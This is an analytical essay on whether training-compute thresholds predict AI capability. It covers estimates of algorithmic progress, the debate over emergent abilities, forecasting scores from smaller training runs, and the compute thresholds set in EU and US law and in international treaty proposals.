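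Estimates of algorithmic progress from small samples are very noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a full year, that is an efficiency gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million. Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives this example as a warning. Across the studies it collects, the estimates and their error bars range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho, who wrote the essay, guesses 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

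The table applies these rates to an example capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023. The last column shows how long a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need to catch up if its own compute stayed the same.

| Yearly gain | Basis | FLOP needed in 2026 | Years to make up a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 2×10^24 | 8.5 |
| 3× | Text prediction, as usually quoted | 4×10^23 | 4.2 |
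| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 5×10^22 | 2.6 |
| 10× | Ho's guess of 2026 | 10^22 | 2.0 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 2×10^21 | 1.7 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 5×10^19 | 1.1 |

The last row is hard to believe because it implies that in 2026 a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023 with about a twentieth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. Most of MIRI's slopes come from periods of less than a year, and the fastest rates probably can't continue for several years at the same level of capability.

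Prices offer a check that doesn't depend on estimates of training compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of running a whole benchmark and finds that the price of a given score has fallen 5× to 10× a year. Price per token has often fallen much faster, but newer models tend to use more tokens for each answer. Among open models, algorithms account for a fall of about 3× a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

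*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two other well-known figures, and all three imply that costs halve every six to eight months. But the first of those two concerns training compute for text prediction, and the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three figures measure different things, so their agreement is weak support for any of them.

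### Gains that depend on the scale of training

The formula for C*(t) assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training three kinds of small language model. Two were Transformers, the design behind today's language models. One was modern, and the other lacked most of the improvements made since 2017. The third was an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced.

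Most individual improvements to the Transformer reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The savings also overlapped. The individual gains, including the switch from the LSTM, multiply to 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. The post-2017 improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale in the experiments, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8× at a high level of prediction error to 29× at a lower one.

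Scaling laws explain how this can happen. Let ε be the prediction error above the floor that no model can beat. In the form given by Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, the compute needed to reach ε is

C = (A/ε)^(1/α),

where A and α depend on the training method. A method that lowers only A divides the required compute by the same factor at every level of error. A method that raises α saves a larger factor the lower the error has to be. Small changes in α have large effects. With Gundlach's measured exponent of 0.093, halving ε takes about 1,700 times as much compute, while an exponent of 0.106 would reduce this to about 700 times.

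Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training budgets of 2023 and reconstruct a total efficiency gain of 3,360×. They attribute a gain of 352× to the Transformer and a further 3.7× to a better balance between model size and training data, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For runs of only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over a decade may have been just 20×, less than the improvement in hardware.

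If this is right, a steady yearly gain is partly an artefact of growing budgets. Transformers with the latest improvements appear to gain 63% a year over LSTMs simply because developers train them with more compute, while their advantage over a plain Transformer stays at about 2×. The compute required for a given capability would then fall sharply when someone invents a better design and stay level until the next invention, instead of declining every year. Measured efficiency would also stop improving if training budgets stopped growing, so a forecaster who multiplies g by a would count some of the growth in compute twice.

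The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test better data or post-training. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, and better data seems to explain that improvement more easily. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs don't look different enough to account for that, so much of the gain probably came from filtered and synthetic training data.

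### Reinforcement learning and inference compute as substitutes

Developers can also raise capability without a larger pre-training run by adding reinforcement learning and letting the model reason for longer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more pre-training compute GPT-4o, a non-reasoning OpenAI model, would have needed to match o1, the company's first reasoning model. The gain was around 10× on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics.

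With better algorithms and longer reasoning, a model can outperform another that used more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the capability scale from Ho and colleagues, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a difference about as large as the frontier's gain in a year. If OpenAI had kept increasing pre-training compute a hundredfold with each generation of GPT, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

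Epoch AI explains the result with rough costs. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. For a model like GPT-4.5, that might mean $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, $2 million of post-training could produce an equally good model from only $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and training data than it had time for under pressure from competitors.

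This kind of substitution works best while post-training uses little compute. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, so it would soon make up a large part of the total. Tripling it would then nearly triple the compute for the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

Longer reasoning moves some of the compute from training to use. MIRI compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher. It was also more expensive to run, because it cost about as much per token and used many more tokens for each answer. A threshold in training FLOP would reflect the tenfold drop in training compute but not the extra cost of each answer.

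But reasoning models still beat their base models in mathematics and science when users turn extended thinking off, so not all of the benefit comes from thinking for longer. The training compute needed for a given capability therefore depends on how the developer divides it between training stages and how much compute the user will use for an answer. A forecaster would have to specify both to make a threshold precise.

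It is also unclear what compute belongs to a training run. When a large model writes the training data for a small one, the large model's compute could count too, but the usual totals leave it out. They also leave out experiments. Counting experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

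### When effective compute restates capability

Effective compute can in principle include all these gains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies 4.5× annual growth in physical compute by 3× for better training algorithms and another 3× for post-training, and concludes that effective compute grows more than 30× a year. The post-training figure is an informal estimate from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Multiplying also assumes the gains are independent, but Gundlach's experiments suggest they can overlap.

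There is a deeper problem when the efficiency gain comes from capability scores. In the equation from Ho and colleagues, the quality of a model's methods is whatever compute doesn't explain, so b = S − k ln F. Let b0 be the quality of the methods in the reference year. The model's effective compute is then

E = F × exp((b − b0)/k) = exp((S − b0)/k).

F cancels out, so effective compute in this sense is the capability score in different units, and a given score requires a given amount of effective compute by definition. GPT-5 has 28 times the effective compute of GPT-4.5 by this measure, although it probably used less physical compute. The 28 depends only on the difference in their scores and the value of k. It would be about 110 with the lowest k from the Llama families and about 16 with the highest.

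Forecasters usually avoid fully circular reasoning by using an average trend in efficiency instead of a separate value for each model. Their predictions can then fail if progress speeds up or slows down, but such a failure would be evidence against the trend and would not test the threshold itself.

A single score also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the overall index but trails it 164 to 167 in software engineering. Which model would be assigned more effective compute therefore depends on the score used to infer it.

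An independent measurement would use one kind of performance to estimate efficiency and a different kind to test the forecast. Researchers could train models at several compute budgets, using a training method from 2023 and a current one. The efficiency gain would be the ratio of the compute each method needs to reach the same prediction error on text that neither had used for training. The researchers would then predict how much effective compute a separate capability requires, such as completing long software projects, and test whether it appears at that level in models trained by either method. If it did, the threshold would have predicted a result that wasn't used to estimate efficiency.

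Gundlach's experiments compare methods, but at scales far too small to test the capabilities forecasters care about. Larger experiments would be expensive because they would require spending a modern training budget on an outdated method. They would also need another measure for post-training, which often makes a model more useful without making it better at predicting text.

### When physical compute still separates models

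A defender of physical compute can accept that thresholds move and still argue that, at any one date, a model with far more training compute should be more capable, because developers have access to broadly similar methods.

GPT-4.5 supports this claim, even though GPT-5 overtook it. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* fits a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, and its benchmark results were at least as good as this trend predicts.

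The capability scores from Ho and colleagues support the same conclusion. With a k of 0.168, ten times the compute should add about 0.39 points, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 points higher than GPT-4. Nearly two years of better methods would then account for only 0.1 points, whereas the frontier trend would have added almost 0.6. Much of the recent progress in methods therefore seems to have come from reasoning, which GPT-4.5 lacked, though k is too uncertain to be sure how much of the gain came from compute and how much from methods.

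A model trained with more compute is not reliably more capable when the gap in compute is small. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3 was the best open pre-trained model when it came out, and that it used a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the models with the most compute were often not the best. Most of the leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew 5× a year.

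A tenfold difference in training compute is not enough to tell which of two models released at about the same time is more capable, but a hundredfold difference probably is. Better methods erode this advantage over time, which is also why fixed legal thresholds go out of date. At the central estimate of 6× a year, better methods make up a hundredfold gap in 2.6 years, and at MIRI's median rate they do so in 1.7 years.

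## Whether abilities appear abruptly at a given scale of training

A direct way to look for a compute threshold is to compare models that one developer built the same way but with different amounts of training compute. If an ability needs a certain amount, models below it should fail and models above it should succeed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected many cases that seemed to fit this pattern. Researchers have since argued about how many of them result from how the tests were scored.

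### Loss falls smoothly with compute

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A p of 100% gives a loss of 0, and a p of 10% gives a loss of 2.3. A model's reported loss is the average over a large body of text.

This average is the prediction error in the scaling laws described earlier. As a function of compute, it is

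L(C) = L∞ + A/C^α,

where L∞ is the floor that no model can beat. Ten times the compute divides the excess over the floor by 10^α, whatever the starting point. With Gundlach's exponent of 0.093, that removes about 19% of the excess. Fitted curves of this kind span more than seven orders of magnitude.

The curve of loss against training compute has no special point, and neither does the exponential growth of computing. If abilities do appear at a particular amount of compute, the reason must be how they depend on loss.

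### The abilities that seemed to jump

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As training compute increases, scores stay near random guessing up to some point, then rise well above it. Most of their cases use few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few worked examples in its input and gets no further training.

On short arithmetic problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 2×10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 10^23 FLOP. The table gives some of the other cases.

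| Ability | Model family | Training FLOP where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from writing out the steps of eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 9×10^19 |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2×10^22 |
| Gains from step-by-step reasoning on maths word problems | LaMDA | 1.3×10^23 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3×10^23 |
| MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3×10^23 |
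| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 5×10^23 |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 2.5×10^24 |

The Word in Context test provides the best evidence that scale matters. The largest GPT-3 model failed it, and its developers suggested that it failed because it processes text in only one direction. They proposed training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. Google kept the one-directional design for PaLM, and the model's score rose well above chance when Google increased its size from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, which took roughly nine times the compute.

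The figures in the table are approximate. The largest GPT-3 model used 13 times as much compute as the next largest, so the score on MMLU could have started to rise anywhere between 2×10^22 and 3×10^23 FLOP, or risen steadily over that whole range.

### How scoring can produce a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from tests that give no partial credit. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then p^30, which is 0.1% when p is 0.80, 4% when p is 0.90, and 74% when p is 0.99. A researcher who looks only at final answers sees sudden success, although the individual steps improved all along. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that the effect is strongest when there are few models to plot, because the chart then misses the bend in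 the curve.

The scaling law adds something to this argument. If the loss on each step falls as a/C^α, a task of n steps has the score

Q = exp(−n × a/C^α).

Adding steps to a task moves the rise to higher compute but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic axis. Going from 10% to 90% always requires −ln Q to fall by a factor of 22, which takes 22 times the compute if α is 1 and about 480 times if α is 0.5. All-or-nothing scoring therefore delays the visible improvement, but how abrupt the improvement is depends on how quickly single-step errors fall. If α is 1 and the second-largest model in a family scores 10%, the largest model would score about 84% with 13 times the compute, which would look like a jump.

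Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument by replotting results with continuous measures, such as the loss on the correct answer. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they found mostly smooth improvement across model families but accepted that some real discontinuities could exist. A textbook account of the dispute in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes exact-match scores that jump while the underlying loss follows a power law.

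Wei and colleagues had already found that on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, the loss on the correct answer was falling in small models that still scored at chance. They thought this explained only part of the jumps in score, because it did not let them predict the scale at which scores would start to rise. Jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter rather than a series of steps that must all be correct. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the clearest jumps on MMLU were in the social sciences and humanities, where questions involve little multi-step calculation.

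There is also the practical reply that sometimes only the all-or-nothing score matters. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that a metric should be judged by what it shows about mastery of the task as well as by its mathematical form. That seems right, and it means steady improvement can make a model useful quite suddenly.

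But this reply doesn't give forecasters a fixed threshold, because the threshold then depends on the length of the task and the reliability the user needs. A model with a p of 0.99 completes 74% of 30-step tasks but only 5% of 300-step tasks, and it would need a p of 0.999 to complete 74% of the 300-step tasks. Forecasters could also predict the change by measuring p in smaller models, whereas Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as ones that extrapolation from smaller models would not predict.

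### A threshold in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for thresholds in loss instead of compute. They trained more than 30 models of the same design, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. For the three main models, they also tested versions saved about every 43 billion tokens during training, which gave them far more closely spaced data points than Wei and colleagues had.

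Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the twelve tests, including general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. Scores then rose gradually as the loss fell further, rather than jumping.

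Du and colleagues then checked whether scoring explained the bend. For the two exam sets, they replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can change by any amount. This probability also stayed flat until the model reached the same loss, then began to rise. They also used a second continuous measure, the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answers, so lower is better. The Brier score improved before the threshold as well as after it, which looks like the hidden progress that Schaeffer and colleagues would predict.

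However, a Brier score can improve without the model learning any answers. A model that picks one of four options at random, always with full confidence, has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it gives each option 25% instead, the score improves to 0.75, but the average probability it gives the correct option is still 25%. The flat probability of the correct option is therefore better evidence than the Brier score, and it suggests that the bend is real on these tests.

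The shared value of 2.2 is striking, but it is weaker evidence than four independent tests would provide, because one of the maths sets is a translation of the other and both exam sets ask multiple-choice questions at school, university or professional level. Du and colleagues suggest that these tests have a threshold because they are harder than the other eight. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why models start to succeed at exams and word problems at the same loss.

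If a developer fixes the data, the design and the number of training tokens, a larger model has a lower loss, so a threshold in loss is also a threshold in compute. Models from different developers, however, can reach the same loss with different amounts of compute. Du and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model took about 10^23 FLOP to train in full, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. It passed the MMLU threshold during that run, with at most a third of the compute of the GPT-3 model in the table. Meta's LLaMA-13B also beat the largest GPT-3 model on MMLU with less compute, because Meta used more training text and filtered it better.

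Forecasters can't use a loss of 2.2 as a universal level either. Loss depends on the text researchers measure it on and how they divide that text into tokens, so the same model would have a different loss under another developer's conventions.

### Sudden learning within a training run

Two training runs with the same data, design and compute can end differently. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained identical models and changed only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. In one experiment, they trained small models to add and tested them on numbers of lengths not used in training. The results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average.

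The researchers checked whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters. They gave each model the correct answer one token at a time and recorded its highest loss on any token. This measure is continuous, since a small change in the model's probabilities changes it only slightly. The models still fell into two clusters.

If large models behave the same way, more compute might raise the chance of success without improving every run. Suppose 20% of runs succeed at one size and 60% succeed at a larger one. The average over many runs rises smoothly with size, but a developer that trains one model of each size sees only one success or failure at each size. In 8% of cases, the smaller model would succeed and the larger one would fail. The apparent threshold would depend partly on luck. It is unclear how far this result extends beyond small models, because nobody trains a frontier model dozens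 of times to find out.

Grokking is another kind of sudden change. A small network trained repeatedly on a limited set of examples may first memorise them, answering those correctly but new ones no better than chance. After much more training, its score on new examples rises from chance to nearly perfect. This is more than an effect of scoring, because the learned computation has changed from stored answers to a general rule. Zhao and Ren therefore treat grokking separately from effects of scoring, and describe it as delayed generalisation.

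Grokking is not evidence for a compute threshold in large models, because the change comes as one network keeps training on the same examples after it has already fitted them. Du and colleagues point out that large language models usually haven't fitted their training text as a whole. They suggest that a model might still go through something similar on a narrow pattern, such as addition, while the rest of its training is far from complete.

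Other studies also find abrupt changes that don't depend on an all-or-nothing score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jumped together in small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which jumps reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms.

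Abrupt learning of single skills is compatible with a smooth loss curve. Zhao and Ren show this with a simple model in which language consists of many patterns, ranked from common to rare. The pattern of rank r turns up with a frequency proportional to r^(−ζ), and adds an amount proportional to r^(−β) to the loss until the model learns it. The model learns each pattern completely the first time it sees it. After D examples, it has probably met the patterns up to a rank proportional to D^(1/ζ), and the loss from all the others is proportional to

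D^(−(β−1)/ζ).

For example, if β is 1.3 and ζ is 1.5, the exponent is 0.2, and using ten times as much data cuts the remaining loss by about 37%. The total loss follows a power law even though the model learns each pattern in one step.

Suppose a model could learn a rare pattern from a single example. The pattern becomes likely to appear in the training text once the amount of data, D, times the pattern's frequency is about 1, so doubling its frequency halves the data the model needs. Real models need more than one example, but this idealised case shows what could determine where a jump occurs. The jump would be real, but a developer could move it by choosing different text.

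### Predicting scores from smaller runs

If scores can be predicted from smaller models, forecasters don't need to guess at thresholds. In an early success, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems using models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. Performance on some individual problems didn't follow a steady trend, however.

The method has since been tested more widely. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They found that scores on 12 benchmarks fit the formula

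−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero. This is the same curve as the one for a task with many steps, with A in place of n × a. Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula because it fits, and don't claim to know why it does.

They fitted the formula, which predicts scores directly from compute, to runs of between 3×10^18 and 6×10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on maths word problems. They also tried predicting the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. This was less accurate, even though the loss tracks the score closely, because errors in the first step carry over into the second. The average relative error was more than 6%, compared with 2% for the direct formula.

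Next they tested how much compute the fitted runs must cover for a reliable forecast. They varied the cutoff between fitted and predicted runs from 6×10^19 to 5×10^22 FLOP, and counted a forecast as a success if its average relative error was below 10%. For each benchmark they estimated the cutoff above which success was more likely than failure. This cutoff depended on both the benchmark and the formula. The direct formula was the most reliable across the range tested, while predictions that used the loss as an intermediate step needed a much higher cutoff.

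A forecaster can use these levels to decide how much data to collect, but a model doesn't change when it crosses one. A higher cutoff includes more informative runs, but it also leaves a shorter distance to predict. The largest run in the study used more than 600 times as much compute as a cutoff of 6×10^19 FLOP, but only about 6 times as much as a cutoff of 6×10^21. Some of the improvement at higher cutoffs must therefore come from forecasting less far ahead.

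When fitting the formula, Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because the results were too noisy. The method therefore predicts how a score will keep rising once it is above chance, but it has not been shown to predict when a score will first rise above chance, which was the puzzle that Wei and colleagues raised. The range is also short, since frontier training compute grows 6.7-fold in about 14 months at the recent rate of 5× a year. Grok 4's training run was more than 10,000 times larger than any in the study, and the study's models had no reinforcement learning or other post-training.

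### What kind of threshold the evidence supports

Comparisons between developers show that an ability doesn't require a fixed amount of compute. Wei and colleagues list step-by-step reasoning as beginning to help with maths word problems at 1.3×10^23 FLOP. The training runs whose results Krajewski and colleagues predicted used less than a third of that, and their error figures imply that those models solved nearly 60% of such problems. A tenth of the models' training text came from a collection of worked maths, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Wei and colleagues had warned that better data or training could lower the scale at which an ability appears, and said they weren't claiming that any specific scale was required.

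Compute isn't sufficient either. Krajewski and colleagues also trained models of the same design on general web text alone, using up to 6×10^21 FLOP. These models stayed at chance on maths and programming, while models trained on the mixed data with no more compute scored well above chance.

The overall trend would break only if many abilities started improving at about the same point. The shared threshold of 2.2 is the best sign that they do, but it covers only four related tests, and the other eight in the same study improved smoothly from the start. The levels in Wei and colleagues' list differ by a factor of about 28,000. When starting points are spread that widely, abilities can appear suddenly one after another while the average over many tests rises steadily.

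The evidence supports a weaker version of the first claim. When the data and model design stay the same, performance on some tasks remains at chance until training reaches a certain level, and for at least a few of those tasks the scoring method doesn't explain this. Developers can use this pattern when scaling up their own models. It is much less useful for forecasting several years ahead, because the data and methods will have changed by then, and no one has yet shown how to predict that level from models that all still perform at chance.

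## Compute thresholds in law as predictors of capability

Several legislatures have written compute thresholds into law. Such a rule is a classifier, because it uses training compute alone to predict which AI models have some capability or pose some risk. It only needs to put most models on the correct side of the threshold while it applies, so compute can be a weaker predictor than a forecast would require. The rule doesn't need to give a date or explain why abilities appear, and legislators can change the threshold later.

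### Current levels and their legal effect

The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". This classifies it as a model with systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks.

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the compute threshold, or after the developer learns that it will, which can be before training starts. The developer may argue that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

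The Act counts more compute than most published estimates do. The European Commission's *Recital 111* includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the total, as well as pre-training. It also says thresholds "should be strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk, which provides a standard for judging the rule.

| Rule | Level | Effect of crossing it | Status in October 2026 |
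|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose AI | 10^23 FLOP | The model counts as general-purpose if it can also generate language, images or video | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, which the developer can contest | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The model counts as a frontier model, and its developer has to publish safety information | In force |
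| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Duties similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

California applies its heavier duties only to developers that exceed both a FLOP threshold and $500 million in annual revenue. The revoked federal order set a threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which implies that its drafters did not think one threshold suited every kind of risk. As far as public estimates show, no model released while the order applied reached the general threshold. The largest model of 2024 was GPT-4o, at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025).

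EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. The 10^25 threshold is still in the text, though the Commission can change it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's reported priorities for the year. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

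### Sorting real models

A threshold can make two kinds of error. It can flag a model that lacks the capability of concern, which is a false alarm, or pass over a model that has it, which is a miss. How to balance them depends on what each costs. Let p be the probability that a model has the capability, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of reviewing a harmless model. A review is worthwhile if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

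p > F/(F + M).

If failing to review a model that has the capability is 99 times as harmful as reviewing one that lacks it, regulators should review any model with more than a 1% chance of having the capability. This filter will produce many false alarms, which is acceptable if a second check can clear them with little effort.

Counting errors requires specifying which capability matters. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The table uses a looser standard, whether a model was near the frontier in late 2025, for seven models with public compute estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the two models in the lower left as near-frontier.

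| | Near the frontier in late 2025 | Well behind the frontier by then |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Grok 4 (5×10^26) | GPT-4o (3.8×10^25), Llama 3.1 405B (4×10^25), Gemini Ultra (5×10^25) |
| Below 10^25 FLOP | DeepSeek-R1 (4×10^24), gpt-oss-120B (5×10^24) | GPT-3 (3×10^23) |

The EU's threshold predicts capability poorly in this sample. Only one of the four models above it was near the frontier, and two other models near the frontier fell below it. A threshold of 10^26 would exclude the three models that were not near the frontier but would still miss the same two that were.

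The three false alarms were among the strongest models available when they were released, so the rule classified them correctly at first. The two misses are uncertain because both models are within a factor of 2.5 of the threshold, and even well-documented compute estimates can be off by a factor of 3. The Act's broader way of counting compute might also put them above the threshold. Under a strict reading of the definition, both misses become correct results, because a model that is only near the frontier doesn't match the most advanced ones.

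Seven models are also too few to estimate an error rate, and they are not a random selection. Developers of most leading models don't disclose training compute. When Scher and colleagues plotted notable recent models, they had confident estimates for only some. GPT-4's estimate is too uncertain for outsiders to place it confidently above or below either threshold. GPT-5 is probably above 10^25, but it is unclear whether it is above 10^26. A developer knows its own total and can apply the rule, but researchers can't properly test how well the rule predicts capability while so many totals are secret.

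### How many models will cross a fixed line

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above each level up to 2028. They start with the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1× a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of training compute. They assume the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute.

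The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three rows are running totals, and the last counts only models released in that year.

| Models | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 31 (23–39) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

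Kumar and Manning checked the method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and all of them fell within its 90% intervals. This is weaker than a backtest because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. The 2024 estimate is a slightly better test. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and Epoch AI had recorded 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value. The database they used covers only notable models, so the method's median estimates are more likely to be too low than too high. The number of models the EU regulates will differ, since some are never offered there and the Act may not cover image and video generators.

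A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP will increasingly cover models far from the frontier. Subtracting the medians for successive years gives about 22 new models above the threshold in 2025, of which 14 would be within a factor of ten of the largest training run. In 2028, only 15 of about 48 new models would be that close. The share near the frontier falls from roughly two-thirds to one-third, while the number of new models regulators have to deal with each year more than doubles.

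Regulators could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. A regulator could announce, for example, that for the next three months its rules apply to any model within a factor of ten of the current record. The number of models covered would then stay at around 15 a year, but developers planning a run a year ahead wouldn't know which rules they would face.

Whether a moving threshold is better depends on what the law is meant to detect. If the target is models that match the most advanced ones, the threshold should rise with the frontier. The complaint that tens of models will soon pass 10^25 assumes this target, as does the Act's definition. If the target is a particular dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that ability requires and it doesn't become safer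 when better models appear. Under the recital, the Commission is to adjust the threshold for "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", but the recital doesn't specify the direction.

### Levels in treaty proposals

Thresholds vary much more in proposals for international agreements than in the laws. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a number. The lowest thresholds are from Scher and colleagues at MIRI, and the next lowest are in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The highest are in *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

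| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No level given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000. At 5× a year, frontier training compute takes more than four years to grow that much. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed every training run in public records up to Grok 4, while one at 10^24 would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B and every model trained with more compute.

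Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities and that setting the threshold too high could be disastrous, so they choose a cautious one. They also expect algorithms to improve before any treaty takes effect, which would make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable than one trained with that amount today. In terms of the formula above, they think M includes human extinction, so even a small p justifies intervention. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite. Neither group bases its figure on a measured relation between compute and danger.

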